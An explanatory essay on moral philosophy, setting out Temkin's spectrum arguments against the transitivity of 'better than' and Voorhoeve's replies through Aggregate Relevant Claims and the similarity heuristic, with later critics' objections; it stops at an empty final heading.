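# Alex Voorhoeve's defence of transitivity against Larry Temkin's spectrum arguments

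## Temkin's spectrum arguments and what they threaten

The relation "taller than" is transitive because if Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. Not all relations are transitive, and "is in love with" is one that isn't. Most philosophers and economists assume that "better than" is transitive. Larry Temkin, a moral philosopher at Rutgers University, argued in his book *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that there is serious reason to doubt this. Alex Voorhoeve replied in *Vaulting Intuition* (2013), a critical notice of the book, that Temkin's central cases do not refute transitivity.

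The relation in dispute is "all things considered better than", which holds between two outcomes when one is better once every relevant factor has its due weight. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, writes it as ">" and separates two principles about it:

- Transitivity: if A > B and B > C, then A > C.
- Acyclicity: if A > B > … > Z, then Z is not better than A.

Acyclicity is a weaker condition than transitivity. It requires only that no chain of "better than" judgements leads back to its starting point. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but A and C are too unlike to rank. Transitivity fails but acyclicity holds, and many people could accept this. Temkin's cases are more troubling because they violate acyclicity too. Anyone who accepts every judgement in such a cycle has to say that each option in it is worse than some other option in it.

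Ordinary decisions rely on transitivity. In *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, Temkin (2014) describes a buyer who has narrowed the choice of a car to seven models. The buyer compares two, discards the worse, compares the better one with the next, and has an answer after six comparisons. Discarding model B because A is better is safe only if no model C could be better than A but worse than B. Transitivity rules out such a model. It is also a premise of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

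### Many people, milder illnesses

A spectrum argument presents a series of options in which each seems better than the one before, but the last does not seem better than the first. If "better than" is transitive, these judgements cannot all be true. In Temkin's many-person case, as Voorhoeve sets it out, option a1 cures one young person of a terminal illness. Option a2 cures a larger number of people of something slightly less bad, such as quadriplegia, and seems better than a1 if the number is large enough. Option a3 cures still more people of a slightly milder condition and seems better than a2. The series continues in this way to az, which cures a vast number of people of a headache.

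Curing one young person of a terminal illness seems better than curing any number of headaches. So a1 seems better than az, although each step from a1 to az seemed an improvement.

These reactions reflect two principles. Temkin's First Standard View holds that a smaller benefit to more people is generally better than a larger benefit to fewer, provided that enough additional people benefit and that neither the benefits nor the people's starting points differ too much. His Second Standard View holds that giving a very large benefit to relatively few people is better than giving a very small one to virtually any number.

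The order in which the numbers enter matters because the Second Standard View must hold for whatever total the First Standard View produces. On the First Standard View, curing some number of people is enough to make a2 better than a1, and curing some larger number is then enough to make a3 better than a2. If each of ten steps multiplies the group by ten, a spectrum that starts with one person ends with ten billion headaches, and Temkin can raise the factor if ten is too low. Voorhoeve fairly complains that phrases such as "sufficiently low" and "virtually any number" are too vague for anyone to deduce that az is worse than a1. He suggests fixing this by assuming outright that curing one young person of a terminal illness is better than saving any number of people from a headache.

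With that assumption, the judgements contradict each other. The neighbouring judgements are a2 > a1, a3 > a2, and so on up to az. By transitivity, the first two give a3 > a1, adding a4 > a3 gives a4 > a1, and continuing in this way gives az > a1. But the comparison of the ends was a1 > az. Both cannot be true, because "better than" is asymmetric, meaning that if one thing is better than another, the second is not better than the first. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, accepts asymmetry without reservation, so he cannot avoid the contradiction by rejecting asymmetry.

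The argument does not depend on the harm being an illness. In a review of *Rethinking the Good*, Kraut retells a version from the book about depression, in which ten people are very seriously depressed six days a week, fifty others are not quite so depressed five days a week, and the series ends with an enormous population who feel "pretty down" once a month. He adds that the same pattern would arise with political freedoms if each step took slightly less freedom away from many more people.

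### One person, milder pains

Temkin's one-person case varies how long the pain lasts instead of how many people suffer it. The person has a very long life, with fifteen mosquito bites a month throughout. In option e1, the life also contains two years of excruciating torture. Afterwards the victim takes a pill that removes all memory of the pain, and there is no lasting damage to body or mind, so the comparison depends on the pain itself. In e2, the torture is slightly less intense but lasts much longer, perhaps two, three or five times as long. In e3, the pain is slightly milder and longer still. The last option, ez, is a life with no torture but with sixteen mosquito bites a month instead of fifteen.

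Here each step seems to make things worse, so e1 seems better than e2, e2 better than e3, and so on. By transitivity, e1 must be better than ez. But almost nobody believes that two years of torture are better than one extra mosquito bite a month, so transitivity conflicts with our judgments about the series. The Standard Views apply here too, with duration replacing numbers. When two pains are close in intensity, a large enough difference in duration determines which is worse. When one pain would ruin a stretch of a life and the other would barely affect it, no difference in duration can make the milder pain worse.

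Temkin put both questions to an audience of about forty at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona in 2012. All of them preferred the shorter, slightly more intense pain, and all but one preferred the extra mosquito bite to the torture. Based on shows of hands at his lectures, he estimates that well over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked answered the same way. His audiences answered a general question about two unspecified pains, and Temkin applied their answer to every step of the series. He thinks this is legitimate, since people did not ask how intense the pains were before answering. But people can agree to a generalisation without having judged each particular pair.

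Stuart Rachels, whom Temkin credits, developed the first spectrum argument against transitivity in an unpublished 1993 Oxford thesis, after reading Temkin's 1987 article on intransitivity. Rachels (1998) later published his counterexamples and noted that Temkin had already endorsed arguments of this type based on earlier drafts. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, finds roughly the same structure in a 1936 article by the economist R. F. Harrod, though Harrod did not explicitly conclude that betterness is intransitive.

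Rachels's published version starts with one year of agony, multiplies the duration by a hundred at each step, and reaches 10^50 years of mild pain after twenty-five steps. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, restates it with durations that only double at each step, but the final episode still lasts 2^25 years, or about 34 million.

An early dispute concerned whether the argument is valid. In 2003 Ken Binmore and Voorhoeve compared it to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles keeps closing the gap to the tortoise but never catches it. Suppose torture has an intensity of 100 and a mosquito bite an intensity of 10, and that for every pain there is *some* small reduction in intensity for which a longer duration would more than compensate. The reductions might shrink as the series goes on, so that the intensities run 60, 43, 35, 30 and so on, always falling but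 never reaching 10. Every neighbouring comparison could then hold, yet no series would get from torture to mosquito bites.

Carlson answers that the flaw is technical. If we instead assume that one fixed reduction, say a single point on the scale, works for every pain, the series reaches the mosquito bite in ninety steps. He finds this stronger assumption just as plausible as the weaker one. He also doubts that people can tell infinitely many levels of pain apart, as the objection requires. I see no good answer to either point, so it is best to treat the argument as valid and dispute its premises.

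Another worry is that the series works like the puzzle about baldness, in which removing one hair never makes a man bald and yet removing all of them does. Kraut thinks Temkin disposes of this worry. The way out of the baldness puzzle is to deny that a single hair never matters. The parallel move here would be to deny the First Standard View, but that would require a reason about pain. Nebel, however, tentatively suggests that spectrum arguments are instances of the same paradox.

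### Two views of what makes an outcome good

Temkin's explanation of the loops starts from a contrast between two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on features of that outcome, whatever the alternatives. Each outcome can therefore be scored on its own, by considering its happiness, equality, freedom and so on. If A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. Betterness is transitive on this view because "is a higher number than" is transitive.

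On the Essentially Comparative View, an outcome's goodness can depend on the alternatives with which it is compared. A factor may matter a great deal when comparing A with B, but less, or not at all, when comparing A with C. A can then be better than B given everything relevant to that comparison, and B better than C given everything relevant to theirs, while A is still worse than C. Temkin thinks this happens in the spectrum cases. People roughly multiply intensity by duration when they compare e1 with e2, but not when they compare e1 with ez.

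This also explains why Temkin rejects the philosopher Oscar Horta's suggestion that the two Standard Views contradict each other. Neither view applies to the comparisons that the other covers. A conflict arises only when we use transitivity to infer from the verdicts about neighbours how the ends of the series compare.

He has independent grounds for taking the Essentially Comparative View seriously. Suppose ten billion people live at a well-being level of 1,000, and consider three possible futures, each of which adds ten billion newcomers with good lives:

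| Future | Existing people | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| IV | 1,100 | group C at 800 |
| V | 800 | group C at 1,100 |
| VI | 800 | group D at 1,100 |

On what Temkin calls the Narrow Person-Affecting View, we should make people who will exist anyway as well off as possible, and bringing someone new into existence harms that person only if he or she could have been better off in another available outcome. IV and V are then equally good, since the same people exist in both and the two groups trade places. V and VI are also equally good. But IV is better than VI, because the newcomers in each would not exist in the other and so could not have been better off there, which leaves only the existing people's loss to count. Anyone drawn to this reasoning already accepts, independently of the spectrum arguments, that an outcome's value can depend on the alternatives to it.

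The link between the two pictures and transitivity is looser than Temkin's presentation suggests. Muñoz points out that internal scores guarantee transitivity only if they lie on a single scale. Suppose three outcomes score (10, 0, 1), (5, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2) on three dimensions of value, and one outcome is better than another if it scores higher on most dimensions. The first is then better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, although no score changes between comparisons. Majority rule is a poor theory of value, as Muñoz says, but it shows that internal scores alone do not entail transitivity. Persson, in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, also argues that the Internal Aspects View can give rise to nontransitivity. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, says he would welcome that result, since it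 would raise another worry about transitivity, but he cannot make sense of Persson's argument for it.

In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield invents a relation on which the taller of two people wins if their heights differ by two inches or more, and otherwise the heavier wins. Suppose three people are 70, 71 and 72 inches tall and weigh 180, 170 and 160 pounds respectively. The shortest beats the middle one and the middle one beats the tallest, both on weight, but the tallest beats the shortest on height. Which factor counts varies from pair to pair, as in the spectrum cases, yet each result depends only on the two people compared and not on who else is available. The relevant factors can therefore shift without the results depending on the feasible set (the options that can be chosen on a given occasion). Voorhoeve's answer to the many-person case relies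 on the feasible set.

### An impossibility argument

For many years Temkin concluded from cases like these that "all things considered better than" is not transitive. He now thinks that claim was too strong. He now sees his arguments as impossibility arguments, which show that several premises, each very hard to give up, cannot all be true. In the spectrum cases the premises are transitivity, the First Standard View and the Second Standard View. Temkin compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who lets one fall, cannot bear to lose it, and catches it by letting go of another.

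This makes his position harder to refute and also less alarming. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, can accept the whole argument and reject the Second Standard View, holding that enough headaches do outweigh a life. Temkin finds that incredible, but he does not say it is incoherent. He points to similar cases in which most people refuse to add small goods together, such as letting an innocent person suffer years of agony so that any number of others can each have one lick of a lollipop. Shelly Kagan, in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), agrees that the beliefs cannot all be true but is mostly not inclined to drop transitivity. Only an example involving infinity seriously troubles him.

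Temkin distinguishes two ways of dropping transitivity. The principle might be false of the outcomes in the series, or it might not apply to them because they are not a single set of options standing in a single relation. He uses "non-transitive" for both and thinks that either would disrupt practical reasoning.

### Whether "better" is transitive by definition

One way to reject the argument at the outset is to say that transitivity is part of what "better" means. The philosopher John Broome holds that transitivity is a logical truth about comparatives. On his view, someone who says that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A has misused the word, much like someone who says the same of three people using "taller".

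Temkin grants Broome that people may use "all things considered better than" so that it is transitive by definition. But he says another common use matters more. On that use, A is better than B if, from an impartial perspective, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable, given everything relevant to comparing the two. Whether this relation is transitive depends on the structure of the good. It is transitive if Temkin's version of the Internal Aspects View is true, and we cannot settle whether that view is true by defining "better than".

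Nebel objects that the spectrum arguments use the words "better than", so anyone who rejects the usual account of such comparatives needs another account of what the premises mean. The demand is reasonable, but Temkin can meet much of it by restating the premises in terms of what there is most reason to prefer. People who found the original judgements compelling will probably find the restated ones compelling too, and the same puzzle will then arise for the restated premises. Broome's point, even if correct, therefore settles less than it seems to. Kraut goes further than Temkin. Of the two Standard Views and the claim that transitivity is a necessary or a priori truth, he finds the last the most open to doubt.

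### The exchange between Voorhoeve and Temkin

Voorhoeve first addressed only the one-person case, in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"* (2008). He argued that people's preferences in this case may come from the similarity heuristic, a rule of thumb that makes them ignore the respect in which two options are alike, and that the example therefore gives insufficient grounds for rejecting acyclicity. Temkin replied in his 2012 book, where he also set out the many-person case at length. In a critical notice published in October 2013, Voorhoeve defended his 2008 explanation against Temkin's reply and responded to the many-person case with a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims.

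In the notice, Voorhoeve grants that whether one distribution of benefits is better than another may well depend on which alternatives are available. But he denies that either of Temkin's two cases threatens the transitivity of "better than".

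## Voorhoeve's answer to the many-person case: describing outcomes more finely

Voorhoeve doubts that the judgements in the many-person case are as widespread as Temkin supposes, and complains that Temkin offers no evidence that they belong to common-sense morality. The only relevant study he knew of, Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden's *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics* (2010), used a questionnaire on the distribution of income to test attitudes to two "tyrannies": giving the worst-off person absolute priority however much everyone else loses, and letting that person lose out for the sake of small gains to many well-off people. Rejecting both is the combination of views that Temkin needs, and Voorhoeve reports that only a minority did so. According to the study's own summary, a majority rejected both tyrannies. The two statements are compatible if a different majority rejected each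 tyranny, since 60 per cent could reject each one while as few as 20 per cent rejected both.

Later evidence supports Temkin more. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) reports an online survey of 532 people. It asked whether preventing some number of cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving one young adult's life, and then asked the same about mild headaches lasting a day. Of the respondents, 63.9 per cent said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, 31.2 per cent said no to both, and only 4.1 per cent said yes to both. Most were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that people interested in the question were probably more likely to answer. Still, it is now hard to maintain that few people share Temkin's judgements, at least among philosophers.

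These judgements may be unreliable. Psychologists have found that people undervalue saving large numbers from harm, which might explain why no number of headaches seems to outweigh a death. Voorhoeve mentions this explanation but does not rely on it. Because many careful philosophers agree with Temkin about the case, Voorhoeve asks what moral view would justify their judgements and whether that view conflicts with transitivity.

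### Aggregate Relevant Claims

He calls the view Aggregate Relevant Claims. He sketched it in the 2013 notice and defended it at length in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). It has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain, and the worse off the person would otherwise be.
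4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it.
5. One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

The adding up in the last clause reflects one way of valuing people equally. Every extra claim of a given strength matters as much as the one before, so satisfying a thousand is a thousand times as important as satisfying one. The relevance test reflects a different way, imagining oneself in each person's position in turn and comparing the claims one against one. The strongest claim always wins such a comparison, and the weaker the claim we satisfy instead, the further we depart from what matters most. Voorhoeve compromises by adding claims up only where this does not take us too far from the one-against-one verdict.

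In the 2015 paper, Voorhoeve ties the limit on which claims are relevant to how much people may favour themselves. Someone about to become paraplegic may use his own resources to prevent it, even if those resources could have saved a stranger's life. Giving them up would be admirable but not morally required, so a claim to avoid paraplegia is relevant to a claim to life. A claim to avoid a headache is not, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

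The philosopher John Halstead had objected that such limits are ad hoc, because their only support is the verdicts they are meant to justify. The appeal to permissible self-concern is a decent answer, since we have views about how far people may favour themselves before we consider any puzzle about numbers. But it does not show that we should compare claims one against one. Voorhoeve assumes that this approach has merit and uses self-concern only to determine when departing from it is especially serious.

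### One death, ten thousand impairments, billions of slight ones

Voorhoeve illustrates the principle with three options, of which the agent can choose only one. The option *death* cures one young person of a terminal illness, *considerable* saves 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and *very slight* saves several billion from a very slight one. He doesn't assign numbers to the strengths of the claims, but suppose they are 100, 10 and 1 respectively. Suppose also that three billion people face the very slight impairment, and that a claim is relevant only if it is at least one-twentieth as strong as its strongest rival.

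The cut-off against a claim of strength 100 is 5, which a considerable impairment meets but a very slight one does not. It drops to 0.5 against a claim of strength 10, so the very slight impairment meets it.

| Feasible set, with labels | Sums of relevant claims | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| death (relevant), considerable (relevant) | 100; 100,000 | considerable |
| considerable (relevant), very slight (relevant) | 100,000; 3 billion | very slight |
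| death (relevant), very slight (irrelevant) | 100; 0 | death |
| death (relevant), considerable (relevant), very slight (irrelevant) | 100; 100,000; 0 | considerable |

Without the labels, the three pairs form a cycle. *Very slight* beats *considerable*, *considerable* beats *death*, and *death* beats *very slight*. With the labels, *very slight* is two different outcomes, and the choices fit a single ranking:

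very slight (relevant) > considerable (relevant) > death (relevant) > very slight (irrelevant)

Each labelled outcome has the same sum wherever it appears in the table, so ranking the outcomes by their sums cannot produce a cycle.

This is fine-grained individuation, which treats the same distribution of benefits as two different outcomes when the available alternatives change its morally relevant features. The rule that permits this, which Voorhoeve takes from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), is that we should distinguish outcomes by the features that count as grounds for choice under the moral view being examined. Requirements of rational choice concern the fit between a person's values and choices, and do not dictate what to value. To test whether a moral view meets them, we have to describe the options in terms of what matters under that view. Relevance is a ground for choice under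 Aggregate Relevant Claims, so it belongs in the description, whereas a feature such as the day of the week does not.

Utilitarians need the same rule. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, imagines someone who must give a good to one of three candidates. Everyone else's happiness favours A over B and B over C, but C would be so miserable at losing to A in particular that C should win when only A and C are competing. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A utilitarian can reply that "A wins and C is crushed" is a different outcome from "A wins against B". Anyone who accepts this reply cannot reject Voorhoeve's reply just because it redescribes the options, though the cases differ in that C's misery affects how well someone's life goes and the irrelevance of a claim does not.

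### Respect or goodness

The choices in the table may not follow the goodness of outcomes, and if they don't, the labels are unnecessary. Frances Kamm, a moral philosopher who defends a similar principle, suggests that curing billions of a very slight impairment would be disrespectful to the dying person, who has so much more at stake than anyone else. On this reading, we should save the one person even though curing the billions might well produce the better outcome, so there is no cycle of betterness to remove.

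Alternatively, the choices might follow the goodness of the outcomes, and Voorhoeve mentions two ways they could. Passing over the dying person for the sake of irrelevant claims might itself be a bad feature of the outcome. Or satisfying the greatest sum of relevant claims might always be worth more than satisfying any number of irrelevant ones. He does not choose between the respect reading and the goodness reading, since he thinks transitivity holds on both.

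Temkin has good reason to resist the respect reading. As Tomlin notes, Temkin's view is about which outcomes are better, whereas Kamm's and Voorhoeve's are about whom we ought to save. Suppose chance determines whether a young person dies or billions of people get headaches. Many who share Temkin's intuition will still think the death is worse, although nobody has treated anyone disrespectfully. The case is also awkward for the labels, because when nobody is choosing, there are no options for the claims to compete over. Voorhoeve could make relevance depend on which outcomes were possible rather than on which somebody could have chosen, but that goes beyond the principle as he states it.

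### Temkin's two replies

Temkin discussed fine-grained individuation in his 2012 book, before the notice appeared, so his replies concern the method in general. One reply is that anyone who adopts the method has conceded that transitivity "fails to apply" to the original options. Voorhoeve answers that transitivity does apply to the labelled outcomes. *Considerable* is better than *death*, and *death* is better than *very slight (irrelevant)*, so *considerable* is better than *very slight (irrelevant)*, which is the correct verdict when all three options are available.

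Both are partly right, because transitivity holds of the labelled outcomes, but nobody can use it to infer a verdict about the third pair of unlabelled options from verdicts about the other two.

He also replies that fine-grained individuation may destroy what makes transitivity useful. A car buyer who compares two models and discards the worse one assumes that each model's value doesn't depend on what else is for sale. Voorhoeve concedes that his principle is more cumbersome than utilitarianism, which lets us compare two options without knowing about the rest. But he thinks the main reason to want transitivity is to avoid dead ends in choice, not convenience.

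He also thinks Temkin exaggerates the inconvenience. Suppose we can cure exactly one group, chosen from the whole series running from terminal illness to headaches, and that when saving a life is possible, only the claims in the first nine options are relevant. The ninth option is then better than the eighth, the eighth better than the seventh, and so on down to the first, which is better than the tenth and everything after it. By transitivity, the ninth option is best, and pairwise comparisons are enough to find it.

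Suppose that the strength of the claims starts at 100 and falls by 30 per cent at each step, while the number of people grows tenfold, and that the cut-off is still one-twentieth of the strongest claim. The ninth group's claims (about 5.8) then pass, but the tenth group's (about 4.0) do not. If the terminal illness becomes incurable, the strongest remaining claim has a strength of 70, the cut-off falls to 3.5, and the tenth option wins. Pairwise elimination still works, but only after the agent has surveyed the whole feasible set and labelled everything in it. The agent also has to start again if an option disappears, even one that had already lost.

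Several critics, among them Alastair Norcross and Derek Parfit, find this perplexing and ask why anyone should take the trouble to find out whether the dying person is curable when the cure will go to others in any case. Voorhoeve replies with an example. You have a spare room and would rather live alone, though taking in an asylum seeker would be admirable. Then an old acquaintance whom you once promised to put up asks to stay. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker, and if you must have a guest you would rather do the greater good. So you house the asylum seeker because the acquaintance asked, though he never gets the room. It would even make sense to check your email to see whether he had asked.

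The example shows that an option nobody takes can reasonably change a choice, but it works because a promise makes some acts impermissible. So it supports the respect reading much more than the idea that how good an outcome is changes with the alternatives.

### Outcomes that nobody can choose between

The labelled ranking also places *very slight (relevant)* above *very slight (irrelevant)*. No one can face a choice between these two, because the same claims cannot be both relevant and irrelevant in one feasible set. Voorhoeve calls the comparison uncommon but not incoherent. He says it makes sense, on the goodness reading, that curing the billions is better when their claims are relevant than when they are not.

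He is surely right that the ranking is coherent, since people often rank things that were never alternatives. An athlete can think it better to win a race against strong rivals than to win the same race against weak ones. But suppose the terminally ill patient is present in both outcomes, and a life-saving drug is available in only one. In both, billions of people are relieved of a very slight impairment and the patient dies. The ranking implies that the outcome without the drug is better even though everyone fares exactly the same in both, which is harder to accept.

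If a health minister knew that a hospital manager would treat the very slight impairments whatever the alternatives, the minister could improve the outcome by withdrawing the drug. This would make the billions' claims relevant, but it wouldn't benefit anyone. A defender could say that a death someone allows for the sake of trivial relief is a wrong as well as a misfortune, and that an outcome with fewer wrongs is better. That is a consistent but substantial commitment. It also means giving up a common assumption in social choice theory, that the goodness of an outcome depends only on people's well-being. Voorhoeve openly accepts this last consequence. Neither problem arises on the respect reading.

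Handfield avoids the comparison by including the feasible set in the betterness relation instead of in the description of the outcome. He writes "better than, given feasible set q", and counts betterness as transitive if it is transitive within each set. He argues that Temkin's cases do not violate this condition because they combine conflicting verdicts from different sets. Temkin would have to require transitivity across sets to get a violation.

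Handfield replies that we should then expect asymmetry to hold across different sets as well, and he doubts that it would. He illustrates this with Temkin's own examples about populations, and the table above shows the same thing. *Very slight* is better than *considerable* when only those two are available, and worse when *death* is available too. Temkin accepts asymmetry only within a given context. If he can restrict asymmetry in that way, others can do the same with transitivity.

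This is why Handfield thinks essentially comparative value gives very little support to intransitivity. Outcomes might lack scores of their own and still be in a transitive order. Suppose one person outranks another if she is at least two inches taller, and otherwise the two are unranked. Nobody has a score, but the relation is transitive. Handfield argues that if outcomes do lack scores, then probably either some of them cannot be ranked against each other or betterness is intransitive. He finds the first much easier to accept. He is less happy with Voorhoeve's labels, which he says beg the question against the essentially comparative view. Once the alternatives are part of an outcome's description, the comparison depends only on the two outcomes as described.

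Temkin can respond with a claim from his reply to Horta, that transitivity can fail even within a single context. Handfield's own height-and-weight relation is an example, since it is cyclic even when all three people are present. Muñoz applies a similar rule to a spectrum of populations. When two populations have a similar average quality of life, the one with more total well-being is better, and otherwise the one with the higher average is better. Handfield can answer that such a rule is not essentially comparative, which would undermine Temkin's explanation of the cycle, but the rule would still produce one.

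Much therefore depends on whether it is still better to cure billions of a very slight impairment than 10,000 of a considerable one when it is also possible to save the dying person. Temkin's pairwise judgements leave this open. If it is still better, the cycle survives in the full set and Voorhoeve's labels are in the wrong place. Aggregate Relevant Claims implies that it is not, which is at least as plausible as the alternative.

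### Groups with mixed claims

Tomlin thinks defenders of views like Voorhoeve's have convincingly answered the charges about transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. His own objection concerns groups whose members have claims of different strengths, unlike the groups in Temkin's series, where everyone in a given group has the same condition. He supposes that mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, and severe impairment to death, but that mild impairment is not relevant to death.

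A lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten people from severe impairment. The crew's ethics adviser sends the boat to the hundred because they have the greater sum of relevant claims. The crew then learns that someone with the hundred is dying, and the adviser orders the boat to turn around. If relevance depends on the strongest claim anywhere in the situation, adding the dying person's claim makes that group less worth saving, because the hundred mild claims become irrelevant and the ten severe claims outweigh one death.

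The goodness reading makes this worse. Suppose the dying person was there from the start but nobody could save him. Curing the hundred while he dies is then better than saving the ten, and saving the ten is better than curing the same hundred and saving him too. The labels prevent a cycle here only by implying, given transitivity, that the outcome in which he dies is better than the one in which he lives, which hardly anyone could believe.

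The obvious repair is to measure each claim only against claims in the opposing group. The hundred then stay relevant and the boat keeps its course, but Tomlin has another case that troubles this rule. Suppose one dying person narrowly loses to ten people facing severe impairment. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the losing side, and a billion such people join the winning side. The one added to the losing side counts because the claim is measured against severe impairments, while the billion don't count because their claims are measured against a death, so the losing side can now win. Tomlin tries two more elaborate rules and finds that, under each, adding someone to a group sometimes makes the group less worth saving.

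For simplicity, Voorhoeve had limited his discussion to options whose claims are all relevant or all irrelevant. This restriction protects his answer to Temkin's series, but it is a weak defence of the principle itself. Real health systems routinely treat groups with both kinds of claim, and Tomlin sees nothing in the arguments for the principle that would justify the restriction.

Joe Horton has since used results like these to pose what he calls a fatal dilemma for every view that limits aggregation. Either a losing group can overtake a winning group despite gaining fewer and weaker claims than the winning group gains, or two losing groups, once merged, can beat the merger of the two groups that beat them separately. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, a reply to Horton, concedes that the overtaking result would be devastating but argues that such views can avoid it. They cannot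 avoid the merging result, but according to the reply it is not devastating.

On the strengths used earlier, eleven considerable impairments (110) outweigh one death (100), and sixty very slight impairments (60) outweigh five considerable ones (50). When the two choices are merged, the outweighed claims total 150, but the claims that outweighed them total only 110, because the sixty very slight claims don't count against a death. This result is tolerable for anyone who already accepts that trivial claims stop counting when a life is at stake. The lifeboat case is harder to excuse, because the crew could have saved both the dying person and the hundred.

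## Voorhoeve's answer to the one-person case: why the intuitions may mislead

The labels that removed the cycle in the many-person case don't help when everything happens to one person, because there are no competing claims to label. Voorhoeve therefore argues that we have good reason not to trust our judgements here, rather than looking for a moral view that would justify them.

### How long a life the argument needs

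Voorhoeve first objects to the length of the lives. He draws on David Lewis, who held that someone remains the same person only while enough psychological connectedness persists, meaning links of memory and similarity in beliefs, values, tastes and aims. On this view, someone who changed at the normal human rate but lived as long as Methuselah would not stay the same person throughout. If self-interested concern depends on these links, it cannot extend far beyond a normal lifespan. We could imagine creatures who change more slowly, but Voorhoeve thinks we would be poor judges of what is good for them.

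This is a problem for Temkin because the pain has to last much longer at each step. If it starts at two years and doubles each time, it can double only five times within a life of eighty years.

Temkin suggests that a short series might be enough. A man of 5 feet 2 is very short and a man of 6 feet 4 is very tall, but only seven two-inch steps separate them. If seven similarly small steps led from torture to a mosquito bite, and the duration doubled each time, the choice would be between one year of torture and 128 years of mild discomfort. Voorhoeve jokes that the analogy shows only that it may take seven small steps to get from torture by a short man to torture by a tall one, and complains that Temkin does nothing to support it.

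Temkin also notes that the limit disappears if many people suffer at the same time, but Voorhoeve has his other answer for those cases.

### A shortcut that produces cycles

Suppose Temkin did find a short series that most people judged in a cycle. Voorhoeve would still not count this against transitivity, because he thinks a familiar shortcut could explain it. The psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein described this shortcut, the similarity heuristic. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, set out its three stages for a choice between options that differ in two respects:

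1. If one option is better in both respects, choose it.
2. Otherwise, if the options are similar in one respect only, ignore that respect and choose the option that is better in the other.
3. If neither stage settles the choice, use some other criterion.

They illustrate it with three job applicants. In the version below, an employer treats two scores as similar if they differ by at most one point, and chooses the more intelligent applicant if the first two stages do not produce a choice.

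| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

Applicants x and y are similar in intelligence, so the employer chooses x, who has more experience. For the same reason, the employer prefers y to z. But x and z differ by two points in intelligence and four in experience, so the employer moves to the third stage and chooses z. The employer therefore prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

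People have good reasons to choose this way. It is easier to compare pain with pain and money with money than to decide how much money a pain is worth, and in everyday life people rarely face options arranged to produce a cycle. Tversky arranged options that way in his experiments, and many subjects chose in cycles. When he told them so, they typically thought they had made a mistake. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of his experiment with lotteries and find that many people predictably fail a standard statistical test of transitivity.

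### From job applicants to pains

Neighbouring pains in Temkin's series are similar in intensity but very different in duration. Someone who uses the heuristic will therefore give intensity too little weight, or none, and prefer the shorter pain.

Torture and mosquito bites differ greatly in both respects, so people cannot use the heuristic to choose between them. Here Voorhoeve relies on a second finding, that people evaluating painful episodes give surprisingly little weight to duration unless something draws their attention to it. In *Preferring more pain to less*, Perrett (1999) discusses experiments by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people judged one episode worse than another that contained more pain. For example, if a doctor adds a period of diminishing pain to the end of a procedure, the patient may remember the whole procedure as less painful.

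Voorhoeve expects people who compare torture with mosquito bites to focus mostly on the huge difference in intensity. Duration then counts for a lot when they compare neighbouring cases on the spectrum and for much less when they compare the two ends, which is enough to produce a cycle. Voorhoeve first gave this explanation in 2008.

Temkin also thinks that duration counts for more in some comparisons than in others. He and Voorhoeve disagree about whether this is a fact about value or a quirk of human attention. The psychological evidence doesn't settle the question, but it weakens Temkin's case. If people shift their weights in this way when they choose between lotteries, their doing so with pains is not much evidence that duration really matters more in some comparisons of pains than in others.

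### Temkin's reply

Temkin answers that anyone who blames the heuristic must reject at least one judgement about neighbouring pains, which he finds deeply implausible. He asks whether Voorhoeve would really choose four years of pain at −596 over two years at −597.

Voorhoeve replies that a series with such small steps can't fit into a life. Each step doubles the duration and reduces the pain by only one unit. Starting from two years, 33 doublings give about 17 billion years, which is more than the age of the universe, but the pain has only fallen from −597 to −564. Reaching −1 would take 596 doublings and more than 10^179 years.

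A series that fits into a human life needs much larger steps. With seven equal steps from −597 to −1, the first choice would be between one year at −597 and two years at about −512. The last would be between 64 years at about −86 and 128 years at −1, where the longer pain is clearly better. Unequal steps don't solve the problem. If people compare neighbours by multiplying intensity by duration, and torture is more than 128 times as intense as the final pain, at least one of the seven steps must reduce the total. Temkin never explains how to measure pain on such a scale, as Voorhoeve also complains, so these figures are only illustrative.

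The limit on length and the heuristic therefore work best together. In a long series, the judgements about neighbouring options look safe, but the last option lasts far longer than anyone can reliably judge. In a short series, we can judge the first and last options, but the steps are so large that the heuristic could easily hide a mistake. Not everyone accepts the doubt about long durations. In *Intuitions about large number cases*, Pummer (2013) criticises philosophers who dismiss our intuitions about torture and hangnails because we cannot properly imagine very large numbers.

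### An experiment with patients

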